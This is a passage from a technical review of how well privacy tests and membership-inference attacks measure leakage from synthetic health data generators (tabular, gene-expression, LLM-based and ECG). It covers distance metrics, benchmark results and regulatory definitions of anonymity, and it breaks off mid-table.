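Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion generators for tables, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. They trained ten models with each generator and produced one dataset from each model. All 20 datasets passed the DCR test. For each model, the team then ran two attacks on 200 training records and 200 records not used in training. One attack used only the generated data, and the other used the model's internal parameters.

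The attack on the generated data identified more than 5% of training records for most of the datasets, and more than 10% for some, with no false positives among 200 records that were not used in training. With access to the model, the attack identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for over half of the ClavaDDPM models, by the same criterion. Finding no false positives among 200 records is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

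If a high average distance to closest record (DCR) meant good privacy, it should have had a strong negative correlation with attack success rate. For attacks on the generated data, the correlation was 0.47 for TabDDPM and 0.10 for ClavaDDPM. For attacks with access to the model, it was 0.11 and −0.03. Each correlation is based on ten datasets, so even the 0.47, which is positive rather than negative, could easily be due to chance.

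### What distance tests are good for

Platzer and Reutterer defend distance tests that use a holdout set. If synthetic patients resemble patients held out of training as closely as they resemble training patients, anyone who finds a close match to himself in the file can plausibly call it a coincidence. The test requires no knowledge of the generator, and a data holder can repeat it for every release. Platzer works at MOSTLY AI, which sells synthetic data software.

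Computing demands matter for large data holders. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes synthetic versions of billions of records every week and could not train hundreds of extra generators before each release. The paper keeps the distance-based approach but models the whole distribution of distances instead of relying on a single cut-off.

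Distance tests detect outright copying. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) built deliberately leaky datasets by mixing training records with other real records, and the DCR score rose with the share of copied records. The score performed poorly when they instead disguised the training records with random noise.

A share close to 50% is not strong evidence that the synthetic data are independent of individual training records, although Platzer and Reutterer treat it as such. The generator in the earlier example, which copies a record once in every 1,000 draws, would score 50.05%. In a file of 10,000 records, chance alone moves the share by about half a percentage point, which would hide the effect of the copying. Passing a holdout-based test is therefore weak evidence that the most exposed patients are protected, although failing it is a good reason not to publish the dataset.

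Releasing similarity scores can itself leak training data. Yao and colleagues cite work by Ganev and De Cristofaro in which an adversary reconstructed entire training records by repeatedly generating data and looking up their similarity scores.

### Stronger attacks and cheaper ones

Newer tools are designed to find more leakage without training hundreds of generators. *Synth-MIA* is a software library that runs 13 attacks requiring no knowledge of the generator and reports the result of the most successful one. In its benchmark of 48 datasets and nine generators, every attack was sometimes the most successful, so an auditor who ran only one would often have underestimated the leakage. The average run took about three minutes.

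The benchmark also included a version of the share measure, which correlated only weakly (0.225) with the best attack's AUC. Two generators, TabSyn and TVAE, had the same average share of 0.758, but the best attack identified 4.3% of training records for TabSyn and 3.0% for TVAE without a false positive. The usual ideal of 50% doesn't apply to these shares because one of the two sets compared was eight times as large as the other, and a larger set usually contains a closer neighbour.

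Reporting the best of many attacks can overstate leakage, because every AUC varies by chance and the highest of several will tend to exceed 0.5 even if nothing leaks. In a dataset of 1,000 records, *Synth-MIA* would have about 100 holdout records to test on, and the best of ten independent attacks would average an AUC of about 0.55 with no leakage. The real attacks overlap and many of the datasets are larger, so the effect on the benchmark should be smaller. Still, the average best AUCs were only 0.54 to 0.59, and some of the excess over 0.5 is probably due to chance. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the attack on one group of patients and scoring it on another.

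Gen-LRA, the attack introduced in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, can detect imperfect copies. It estimates the density of patients from a reference set with and without the target, then measures how much adding the target raises the probability of the synthetic records nearest to it. By default it uses the ten nearest, so it can combine weak evidence from several records, whereas DOMIAS uses the density at a single point.

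The paper tests this in a simulation with 500 training patients and 40 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the synthetic records are training records with noise added. When the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.7, the nearest-distance attack, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA all have an AUC of around 0.69. Between 0.7 and 1.5, the AUCs of the nearest-distance attack and DOMIAS fall sharply, while Gen-LRA continues to work. On 1,525 synthetic datasets from real generators, Gen-LRA had the highest AUC in 38.6% of runs, more than twice as often as any other attack.

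Scassola and colleagues propose a test called ReMIA that needs less computation because it requires training the generator only twice. They split the real data into two groups and train one generator on each to produce two synthetic datasets. A classifier learns to tell the synthetic datasets apart, and the tester then checks whether it can also tell which group each real record came from. If it can, the generators must have passed on details of their own training records. No real adversary would face this task, but the test needs little data because each group provides records that the other group's generator never saw.

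They compared the tests on three non-medical datasets with up to eleven generators and counted a leak as detected if the score exceeded 0.5 in every repetition. With four repetitions, random guessing would meet this standard about 6% of the time.

| Test | Generators trained | Extra data needed (1 = size of training set) | Leaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 1 | 3 of 33 |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 | 22 of 33 |
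| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical target | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, most unusual target | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 19 of 21 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the shadow-model attacks required too much computation to run on every generator. All three authors work at Aindo, which sells one of the generators tested. Even so, the gap between DCR and the other measures is large, and it agrees with Yao and colleagues' findings.

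### When an attack fails

A failed attack shows only that the attack did not work on the people it was tried on. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that near-chance results do not rule out disclosure to an adversary with a different method or more information. In the Gen-LRA simulation, all the attacks fell to chance once the noise exceeded about 1.5, although half of the synthetic records still came from individual training patients. The simulation does not show whether a better attack would have found those patients.

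An average can also be near chance when a few people are badly exposed. If an attack recognises 10 of 1,000 training patients with certainty and can only guess about the other 990, its AUC is 0.505. With 1,000 outsiders for comparison, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.013, so the result would look like no leakage. The true positive rate with no false positives would be about 1%, which gives the auditor ten patients to investigate.

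ReMIA may also give a good score to a generator that exposes the most unusual patients. Across datasets and generators, its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of DOMIAS and 0.64 with those of shadow-model attacks on a typical record, but the correlation with attacks on the most unusual record was 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero.

### Fidelity scores that reward copying

A fidelity score based on the training set can rank a generator that copies patient records above one that reproduces the whole population's distribution. Platzer and Reutterer try to correct for this by dividing the distance between the synthetic and training statistics by the distance between the holdout and training statistics. They consider a ratio of 1 ideal, and a lower ratio suggests that the synthetic data are too close to the training set.

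This works only if the synthetic file and the holdout set are the same size. A perfect generator that produced a very large file would have a ratio of about 0.7, because the file's frequencies would contain almost no sampling error. In their demonstration, Platzer and Reutterer generated 50,000 synthetic records for every dataset, although the largest holdout set had about 24,000. With that holdout set, a perfect generator would have scored around 0.86, which an auditor could have mistaken for copying.

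Authenticity scores are based on a check of each synthetic record, which counts as inauthentic if it lies closer to its nearest training record than that training record lies to any other training record. The check therefore adjusts for patients being more alike in some regions of the data than in others. But new patients often fail it too. With a single numerical feature, a fresh draw from the population would fail about two times in three. A low authenticity score therefore means little until the tester has also calculated the score for holdout patients.

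Data-copying tests check whether synthetic records lie closer to the training set than holdout patients do. They make this comparison separately within groups of similar records, so that unrealistic records in one group don't hide copies in another. The tests can still miss a few copied individuals within a large group.

### How often health studies test privacy

*A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data* (Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues) examined 73 studies from 2018 to July 2024, 70 of which evaluated utility. Private data sharing was at least part of the goal in 67 studies, but only 31 of those tested privacy at all. The other 36 apparently assumed that synthetic records are inherently private.

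Most of the studies in the review that did test privacy used similarity measures rather than the shadow-model attacks common in computer science. Some used the same measure of closeness to the real data as a sign of both good fidelity and poor privacy. The review covered tables of patient data but not images or text, and it searched only biomedical databases.

### What a panel of experts recommends

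In 2024, Pilgram and colleagues asked 13 data privacy specialists to rate eleven recommendations over three rounds. The panel agreed on ten, including one against using similarity measures alone to report privacy.

The panel also recommended testing every record instead of a preselected group of vulnerable ones. The results of Yao and colleagues support this, because their method for choosing the 100 most vulnerable records missed many that the attack could identify. For attribute inference, the panel considered the risk unacceptable only if guesses were much more accurate for training patients than for outsiders, and accurate enough to matter.

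Testers should also work out which attributes an adversary could plausibly know and try every combination of them. Twenty attributes give 1,048,575 combinations. Two of the 13 experts disagreed, mainly because deciding what an adversary could know is subjective. A neighbour may well know that someone has diabetes, but is unlikely to know about a rare kidney disease.

For membership attacks, the panel addressed F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of flagged people who were in the training set) with recall (the share of training patients the attack flags). F1 depends heavily on the share of candidates who are members. If half are, an adversary who flags everyone gets an F1 of 0.67 without looking at the synthetic data. The panel therefore recommends a relative score, which is the attack's F1 minus the F1 for guessing, divided by 1 minus the F1 for guessing. It could not agree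 whether 0.2 is a sensible starting point for the highest acceptable value.

The relative score can miss a serious leak. Suppose 10% of the candidates were in the training set, and an attack correctly identifies a tenth of those and flags no one else. Its F1 is 0.18, the same as for flagging everyone, so the relative score is zero. *Neighborhood Watch* points out that privacy researchers usually regard a few confident, correct guesses as worse than many vague ones. Pilgram and colleagues' guidance does allow testers to give precision more weight, and giving it twice the weight raises the relative score in this example to 0.27.

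### When the law treats synthetic data as anonymous

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a draft of its advice on applying this definition, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version is to replace an opinion from 2014.

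The main change in the EDPB's draft guidelines follows a 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what the holder can realistically do with them, so the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. An insurer with its applicants' medical histories and a large reference set could mount attacks that a small university group could not. A privacy test would then be useful legal evidence only if the testers described the adversary they simulated. A file that anyone can download would presumably have to withstand attacks by the best-equipped adversary.

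UK law kept the GDPR's definition. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts without prior knowledge and tries to identify someone. Membership attacks instead assume an adversary who already has the target's record.

Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method concerns which fields a record contains, so a synthetic dataset of ages and diagnoses could probably qualify without any membership test. The "Holland-Netherlands" record would be just as exposed, since country of birth is not one of the 18 identifiers.

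Medicines regulators have started to give advice, but it doesn't settle what counts as private. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* (Guitart, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's proposed scorecard for synthetic medical data includes privacy measures. Guidance linked to the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, puts fidelity first and relies mainly on secure access to limit disclosure. Baschet and colleagues found no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patients as evidence, and want reporting of membership and attribute attacks to become a minimum standard in cardiology.

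Guitart recommends using DCR and the nearest-neighbour distance ratio alongside simulated attacks, and mentions that Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency have suggested a disclosure risk threshold of below 9% for some uses. That figure comes from rules for publishing anonymised clinical trial data, where it roughly means that each patient is indistinguishable from at least ten others. It limits the chance of matching a real record to the right person, which doesn't apply to synthetic records because they don't belong to real people. Nor can a hospital use the threshold to decide what attack AUC or true positive rate to accept.

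## Do the most faithful synthetic records and gene profiles leak the most?

In the 2025 Health Privacy Challenge, teams submitted generators for tumour gene expression profiles. Öztürk and colleagues then compared eleven methods in detail, including four from the challenge. The challenge also invited teams to attack the synthetic data, but nobody submitted a valid attack, so the privacy results come from attacks that the organisers supplied.

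### Eleven generators on two cancer cohorts

Each patient has one profile, which lists the activity of 978 genes in a tumour sample. The smaller cohort has 1,094 people with breast cancer of five subtypes. The larger one has 5,222 people with 12 types of cancer. The team set aside 824 of them as reference data for the attacks. They trained each generator five times on the remaining patients, holding out a different fifth each time. Each synthetic file was the same size as its training set.

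The adversary has the published file and some candidate profiles but no access to the generator. The seven attacks used distances, densities or classifiers, and each generator's results come from the attack that worked best on it. The attacks that need reference data ran only on the larger cohort, because the breast-cancer cohort had no patients left over to provide it.

The table gives fidelity and utility for the breast-cancer cohort and leakage across both cohorts. The discriminative score measures how well a simple classifier tells synthetic profiles from real ones, and about 0.5 is ideal. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the overall difference between the two sets of profiles, and 0 is ideal. Coverage is the share of held-out patients with at least one synthetic profile nearby. Relative F1 is the F1 score of a subtype classifier trained on synthetic data divided by that of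 one trained on real data.

| Generator | Discriminative score | MMD | Coverage | Relative F1 | Best attack's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal | 0.528 | 0.019 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.57 or less |
| Diffusion model | 0.633 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.57 or less |
| Matrix factorisation (NMF) | 0.683 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.83 | about 0.5 |
| GAN (WGAN-GP) | 0.705 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 or less |
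| Variational autoencoder | 0.788 | 0.024 | 1.00 | 0.98 | up to 0.91 |
| GAN for mixed tables (CTGAN) | 0.996 | 0.094 | 0.99 | 0.33 | about 0.5 |
| Graphical model with DP | 0.961 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.85 | about 0.5 |
| Autoencoder with DP | 1.000 | 0.266 | 0.00 | 0.47 | about 0.5 |

The generators' ranking by leakage doesn't match their ranking in any of the three fidelity columns. The variational autoencoder leaks the most, but the diffusion model beats it on the discriminative score and MMD and matches it on coverage. The autoencoder's lead in relative F1 is only 0.03, and only 0.001 in the larger cohort, so it leaks more with almost no gain in quality.

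Utility tracks leakage more closely. In the table, every generator with a relative F1 above 0.9 leaks measurably, while attacks on those below 0.9 perform near chance. Across all 11 methods, attack AUC rose with relative F1 and with the share of genes correctly identified as differing between cancer types. Both correlations were significant only in the larger cohort, and 11 methods is a small sample for a correlation. Expressive neural networks therefore often leak more, but the benchmark doesn't show that they have to.

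### Why the scores disagree

The multivariate normal model draws each profile from a bell-shaped distribution with the averages and correlations of one cancer subtype. The discriminative score particularly favors this model because the classifier behind the score adds up weighted gene activities. Such a classifier easily detects shifted averages, but the model takes its averages from the training data, and the classifier can miss errors in how genes combine. The model's coverage is much worse, probably because the team added noise that gives synthetic profiles 1.5 times the fitted variance.

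Its moderate leakage may also understate the privacy risk. Each breast-cancer training set has about 875 patients, split among five subtypes, so every subtype has fewer patients than there are genes. Correlations estimated from so few patients allow no variation in many directions. Apart from a small numerical correction, each synthetic profile, including its added noise, is therefore a weighted sum of training profiles from one subtype. An adversary could test how closely a weighted sum of synthetic profiles reproduces a target patient's profile. The match should be nearly exact for a training patient but not for an outsider. None of the seven attacks uses this test.

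NMF has the best MMD in both cohorts but covers fewer than 1% of held-out patients. It groups patients with similar patterns of gene activity into clusters, then draws each gene separately from a bell curve with the cluster's average and variance. The synthetic data resemble the real data overall, but hardly any synthetic profile is close to a real patient's because the genes vary independently within each cluster. The method also limits leakage, since its output depends on patients only through cluster summaries. Those summaries can still reveal something about who was included, as accurate averages do.

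The autoencoder's synthetic breast-cancer profiles lie close to training patients, at 0.64 times the distance expected between real patients. This closeness could come from copying or smoothing. With 978 independent features, a generator that gave everyone the average profile would score about 0.71 on the same measure. But smoothing alone would not explain why the membership attack worked so well.

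After training, one variant of the autoencoder uses the real patient data again to learn where the patients sit in its compressed representation. This variant did not consistently leak more than the original, although the extra use of real data might be expected to increase leakage. Öztürk and colleagues suggest that sampling from groups of patients, rather than from individual encodings, may have offset this effect.

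CTGAN probably looks private because it learned little about the patients. Its profiles were easy to recognise as synthetic, and a classifier trained on them did hardly better than guessing. CTGAN also produced strong correlations between genes that are unrelated in real tumours.

### Attack scores that cannot both be right

The benchmark also reports the share of training patients an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 10% of outsiders. Guessing would identify 10%. The best attack on the autoencoder identified up to 92%, which fits its AUC of 0.91. For WGAN-GP and the diffusion model, the share was as high as 72%, which does not fit an AUC of at most 0.57.

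An attack that finds 72% of training patients at that error rate must have an AUC of at least 0.65, because the area under its curve would be at least 0.9 × 0.72 even if it found no more of them until it had flagged everyone outside the training set. The conflict is larger for CTGAN. DOMIAS, the density-based attack, identified nearly all of CTGAN's training patients, which implies an AUC of at least 0.9, but the best AUC reported for CTGAN is about 0.5.

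Öztürk and colleagues attribute DOMIAS's near-perfect scores to collapsed generators, whose output is badly wrong, rather than to ordinary leakage. But collapse alone would not help an adversary tell training patients from held-out ones, because synthetic data far from every real patient are about equally far from both groups.

Tied scores are a more likely explanation. Suppose an attack gives every candidate the same score, which could happen if all the estimated densities round to zero. The adversary can then flag either nobody or everybody, and the AUC is 0.5. Software that uses the first threshold flagging at least 10% of outsiders would flag everybody and report that the attack found 100% of training patients. Partial ties could produce the 72% in the same way. But if the 72% is genuine, the diffusion model and WGAN-GP leak far more than their AUCs suggest.

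Whichever figure is right, the autoencoder is the most exposed of these generators. The comparison between cohorts is less certain. In theory, leakage should fall as the number of patients grows, but the benchmark cannot test this because the strongest attacks were run only on the larger cohort.

### The methods with differential privacy

The benchmark ran two of its differentially private methods with an epsilon of 4, a fairly weak guarantee. Attacks on both generally did about as well as random guessing, but the quality of their synthetic data differed greatly.

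The graphical model sorts each gene's activity into four levels and counts how often each level occurs, both overall and within each cancer type. It adds noise to these counts, then generates synthetic patients from them. Since it never counts pairs of genes, it treats genes as independent once the cancer type is known. A classifier trained on these patients still reaches 85% of real-data performance on breast-cancer subtypes and 91% on cancer types. But in the breast-cancer cohort, the model's output contained no strongly correlated pairs of genes, so it would be useless for studying which genes act together. The model's privacy guarantee also has a gap, because the team used the real data to set the boundaries between the four levels without adding noise.

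The private autoencoder instead adds noise during training. Its relative F1 was 0.47 in the breast-cancer cohort and 0.78 in the larger cohort, where the noise has less effect because there are more patients.

A private version of CTGAN failed or became unstable with an epsilon below 45, because finding safe bounds for 978 genes used up much of the privacy budget. The team ran it at 50, but its pathway scores, which summarise the activity of groups of related genes, were still almost constant. The diffusion model was also trained with a differentially private method, but with so little noise that it has no formal privacy guarantee.

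Adding noise to NMF's cluster averages reduced its relative F1 from 0.83 to 0.29 in the breast-cancer cohort, with no measurable privacy benefit, because attacks on the original NMF were already near chance. The noisy version has no formal privacy guarantee either.

When the team raised epsilon from 1 to 50 for the formally private methods, utility generally rose while attack success stayed near chance. This is evidence that the methods resist the attacks tested, but the privacy guarantee at an epsilon of 50 is far too weak to rule out that a better attack would succeed.

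### Trade-offs built into the measures

The evidence for a trade-off at first looks stronger in ordinary health tables. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators on nine datasets, using 13 measures of fidelity, 19 of privacy and one of utility. Most of the datasets were medical, such as hospital records used to predict falls, but they also included a census and a personality test.

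To summarise these, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measures that vary most across the results. In the main combination, most privacy measures had the opposite sign to most fidelity and utility measures. Three generators with differential privacy were mostly at the private end, while TabDiff, a diffusion model, and a method based on random forests tended towards the faithful end.

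This is partly a result of what the team measured. Several of the privacy scores rise with distance from real records, while fidelity scores rise with resemblance to real data. A generator that produces unrealistic patients will therefore tend to score higher on privacy and lower on fidelity, even if none of the generators compared leaks anything.

The membership test leaves open whether the most faithful synthetic data leak the most, because it attacks a classifier trained on real patients rather than the generator. The adversary can query this classifier and uses the synthetic data to train models that imitate it. A successful attack may therefore reflect leakage from the classifier. Nanevski and colleagues chose this test because attacking each generator directly would have required too much computation, and they acknowledge that the risk from a direct attack could differ.

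The main combination also tracks fidelity more closely than privacy. In eight of the nine datasets, its ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.70 to 1.00 with the ranking by median fidelity and utility scores. For privacy, the correlation ranged from 0.90 on the census data to −0.50 on hospital discharges, where some generators could not run. Results varied more between datasets than between generators, so a hospital could not safely choose a generator from the overall ranking.

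The same problem affects *Synthetic data for pharmacogenetics*, a smaller comparison of seven generators by Miletic, Bollinger and colleagues. It used the records of 142 Swiss patients who had suffered side effects or whose drugs had not worked, with up to 104 variables per patient. Two neural generators trained for 10,000 passes through the data matched the overall distribution better than simpler statistical methods, but scored worse on privacy.

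Their privacy measure, ε-identifiability, is the share of real patients who are closer to a synthetic record than to any other real patient, and is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy. The simpler methods scored 0.25 to 0.35, and the two neural generators scored above 0.4. But a perfect generator that leaked nothing would score about 0.5 if the real and synthetic files were the same size, because a patient's nearest neighbour would be as likely to be synthetic as real. The simpler methods may have scored lower because they produced less realistic patients. Without a holdout comparison, the measure cannot show that the neural generators leaked more.

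Weak privacy attacks can make it seem that higher fidelity doesn't increase leakage. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators of hospital diagnoses using the full set of 6,955 codes in a US intensive-care database. The generators differed widely in quality. A GAN called MedGAN reproduced the frequency of diagnoses best, but a classifier recognised its records as synthetic about 97% of the time. For a small language model, a different classifier was right about 82% of the time.

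Despite these differences, the membership attack was right only 49% to 53% of the time for all five. The attack labelled the half of candidates closest to the synthetic data as training patients, without accounting for the close neighbours that typical patients have anyway. Jiang and colleagues found that its success rose for nearly all the generators as they concentrated on rarer diagnoses. The near-chance averages therefore do not show that the more realistic records were safe.

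### Language models and very small tables

Rare-disease researchers may have only a few dozen records, too few to train most neural generators well. A foundation model, already trained on large amounts of other data, can instead generate more rows for a table from real ones in its prompt. This requires no further training, but the model could copy the real rows into its output.

Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, tested this on 35 public tables, giving each generator 32, 64 or 128 real rows. They compared GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, two language models from 2024, and TabPFN v2, a model designed for tables, against four methods fitted to each table. They ran 13 membership attacks and averaged the results of the best attack on each dataset.

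| Generator | Best attack's AUC | Members found when 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| TabDiff | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TVAE, a variational autoencoder | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |

The two language models differ more from each other than GPT-4o mini differs from the trained generators. SMOTE, which isn't a foundation model, leaks the most. It creates records by interpolating between a real row and one of its nearest real neighbours, so its output necessarily stays close to particular people's records.

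Leakage fell as the number of rows rose for every method except SMOTE. Between 32 and 128 rows, the AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.625 for LLaMA and from 0.617 to 0.563 for GPT-4o mini. Some of this is probably chance. Even if nothing leaked, the best of 13 independent attacks, tested against many outsiders, would average an AUC of about 0.59 with 32 training rows and about 0.54 with 128. The real attacks overlap, which lowers these figures, but GPT-4o mini's results are close enough to them that its true leakage could be small. LLaMA's results are much harder to explain by chance.

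On average, generators with better fidelity, diversity or utility also leaked more. Byun and colleagues tested several changes to LLaMA's prompt, which give better evidence of the cause because the model stays the same. They used the four datasets with the most leakage, which concern concrete, ship engines, solar flares and white wine rather than patients.

Showing the model only 10 rows at a time improved privacy, reducing the best attack's AUC from 0.814 to 0.702, but mainly by making the data worse. The output moved towards common values and lost rare ones, which cut the score for reproducing correlations from 0.232 to 0.036.

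Including summary statistics, such as averages, in the prompt had a different effect. The AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.814, and the correlation score rose from 0.200 to 0.232. The summaries may have helped LLaMA follow the table as a whole instead of relying on individual rows. But the AUC for rows with rare values rose from 0.904 to 0.979, so the people who most need protection might not have benefited.

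### Compared with ordinary anonymisation

A hospital that rejects synthetic data because it leaks still needs another way to share records. A common one is anonymisation, which removes records or makes their values less precise until several patients look alike. In *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the records of 1,727 German patients with blood clots. All had taken an antiplatelet drug with one of two kinds of anticoagulant, and the original research had compared their risks of death and major bleeding.

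The team made one anonymised version that protected every attribute and another that protected only the ones an adversary could plausibly know. They made the synthetic version with software from MOSTLY AI, where one of the authors works.

| | Original | All attributes protected | Selected attributes protected | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,727 | 1,099 | 1,333 | 1,727 |
| Hazard ratio for death (confidence interval) | 1.26 (0.69–2.31) | 2.20 (0.51–9.52) | 2.05 (0.78–5.36) | 1.09 (0.61–1.92) |
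| Hazard ratio for major bleeding (confidence interval) | 1.23 (0.64–2.38) | not calculable | 1.49 (0.49–4.51) | 2.15 (0.90–5.15) |

A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher risk with the newer anticoagulants. The synthetic data came closest to the original result for death, but the selectively anonymised data came closer for bleeding. There were too few events to tell reliably which dataset best matched the original on either outcome. In the group taking the older anticoagulants, the original data had 12 cases of major bleeding and the synthetic data had six.

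Anonymisation removed patients and events, which widened the confidence intervals, so readers could see that information was missing. The synthetic file kept the original number of patients, and its confidence interval for death was slightly narrower than the one from the real data. An analyst who treated each synthetic patient as a new observation could be too confident in a result that the generator had shifted.

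Selective anonymisation also preserved correlations slightly better than synthesis and covered much more of the variety in the original data. It was less vulnerable to membership attacks, too. Membership advantage for ten unusual patients averaged 0.14 with synthetic data and 0.03 with selective anonymisation. For ten typical patients, the figures were 0.05 and 0.04.

These attacks were too weak to show that either version was safe. Anyone with a patient's full record could look for it in the original file, so a good attack on that file should have an advantage close to 1. The attack's advantage was only 0.36 for unusual patients and 0.06 for typical ones.

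Selective anonymisation did worse when an adversary knew more than the team had assumed. The average score for inferring a patient's attributes was then 0.08, compared with 0.02 for synthetic data, and the highest was 0.46, for high blood pressure. The 0.46 reflects a gain of only 3.4 percentage points, since the attack was right for 96% of patients in the data and 92.6% of outsiders. The scoring method divides this gain by the 7.4-point gap between the outsider result and 100%.

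Even in one dataset, the choice between synthesis and anonymisation depended on what the adversary knew and what the researchers wanted to calculate. Halilovic and colleagues recommend checking results against the original data whenever possible.

### Matching the statistics but not the medicine

A generator can improve one kind of fidelity while damaging another. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, show this with an artificial cohort of 50,000 adults. They built the cohort from Australian health statistics and a diagram of which variables cause which, so they knew which relations a good generator should reproduce. They trained four generators on it to see whether the output could support research on heart disease and stroke.

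All four broadly reproduced the distribution of each variable, although two made continuous variables such as blood pressure less varied. Differences emerged when the team used the synthetic data to predict each person's five-year risk. The team checked calibration (whether events happen as often as a model predicts) and measured the error as the calibration slope's distance from its ideal value of 1.

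For the whole population, a model trained on the output of a GAN had an error of 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 of a model trained on the original data. The team then divided people into five groups by how disadvantaged their area was, and found a difference that a hospital checking only the overall error would have missed. The GAN-trained model's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 across these groups, while the error of the model trained on the original data never exceeded 0.08.

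A different generator, which repeatedly hides parts of a reference record and fills them in again, best preserved the links between variables. Software for finding causal links typically found a network in its output that differed in 16 places from the network in the original data, compared with 32 for a diffusion model. However, if the reference records are training patients, the generator could have done well partly by retaining their details. The team did not test whether an attacker could tell whose records were in the training data.

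Synthetic health data can leak even when they are unrealistic, so poor quality doesn't settle the privacy question. In the gene-expression benchmark, the autoencoder's profiles were easier to distinguish from real ones than those of several other generators, yet the autoencoder exposed its training patients the most. Kuo and colleagues argue that synthetic health data aren't yet realistic enough for the trade-off with privacy to be the main concern, and their results show that the data can be too poor for medical research.

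These different kinds of fidelity also require different amounts of information about individuals. A generator can estimate how common diabetes is from all 50,000 people. It has to estimate the risk of heart disease in the most disadvantaged fifth from about 10,600 people, only a few hundred of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Each of those people has more influence on the result, so an accurate figure for the subgroup reveals more about who was included. A study that measures fidelity by overall frequencies may therefore find little loss of privacy, while one that requires accurate risks in small groups may find that fidelity and privacy conflict.

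## Can synthetic heart and intensive-care signals become more accurate and leak less?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. A model that generates ECGs has to get the shape and timing of each beat right and keep the 12 leads consistent with one another.

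ECGs can identify people, too. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, re-identified people in public ECG datasets with 85% accuracy, using data from 109 participants. They also mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that people can be recognised by their ECGs with 75% to 100% accuracy, depending on the device and on the length and timing of the recordings. An adversary may therefore not need the exact recording that a generator learned from, because another recording of the same person, perhaps from a smartwatch, could be similar enough.

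### A loss that compares frequencies

*High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (Sahoo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one change to a diffusion model made its ECGs more accurate and made them leak less patient information. The new version, MIDT-ECG, builds on SSSD-ECG, an existing model that generates 12-lead ECGs to match a list of diagnoses and heart rhythms.

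In each training step, the program adds noise to a real ECG and the network estimates that noise. Subtracting the estimate gives a reconstruction of the original ECG. The usual loss is a squared error, which treats each time point separately. MIDT-ECG adds a second loss, which compares the spectrograms of the reconstruction and the original.

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. To make one, the program cuts the trace into overlapping windows and measures the frequencies in each. Short windows locate the sharp spike in the middle of a heartbeat well, but long windows are better for the slow wave that follows, so MIDT-ECG uses several window lengths. The total loss is the squared error plus a constant times the difference between the spectrograms.

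If the network predicts a perfectly shaped heartbeat a twentieth of a second late, the squared error is large because the predicted and real spikes miss each other, but the spectrogram hardly changes. When noise hides the beat's position, a network trained only on squared error does best by blurring the beat, unless it has memorised when that patient's beats occurred. The spectrogram loss depends much more on the beat's shape than on its exact position, so the network gains less from memorising. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram loss may act as a regulariser, which limits overfitting.

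This is plausible, but the squared error is still part of the loss. The spectrogram loss also compares the network's output with a particular patient's ECG, so a network that memorised that ECG would do well on both.

The "mel" in the name refers to a frequency scale from audio research that follows human hearing. Sahoo and colleagues chose it to emphasise the low frequencies that matter most for diagnosis, but it probably does little here. A trace with 100 readings per second contains no frequencies above 50 Hz, and the standard mel scale is almost linear in that range, giving the lower half 51% of the space. Unless the team rescaled the frequencies, any benefit must come from using spectrograms rather than from the mel scale.

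### Which kinds of fidelity improved

The test used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. The team trained each model on 17,441 recordings and set aside 2,203 from other patients for testing. Besides the original model and MIDT-ECG, they trained two versions that kept the original loss but also received each patient's age group or sex.

| | Original model | With age | With sex | MIDT-ECG |
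|---|---|---|---|---|
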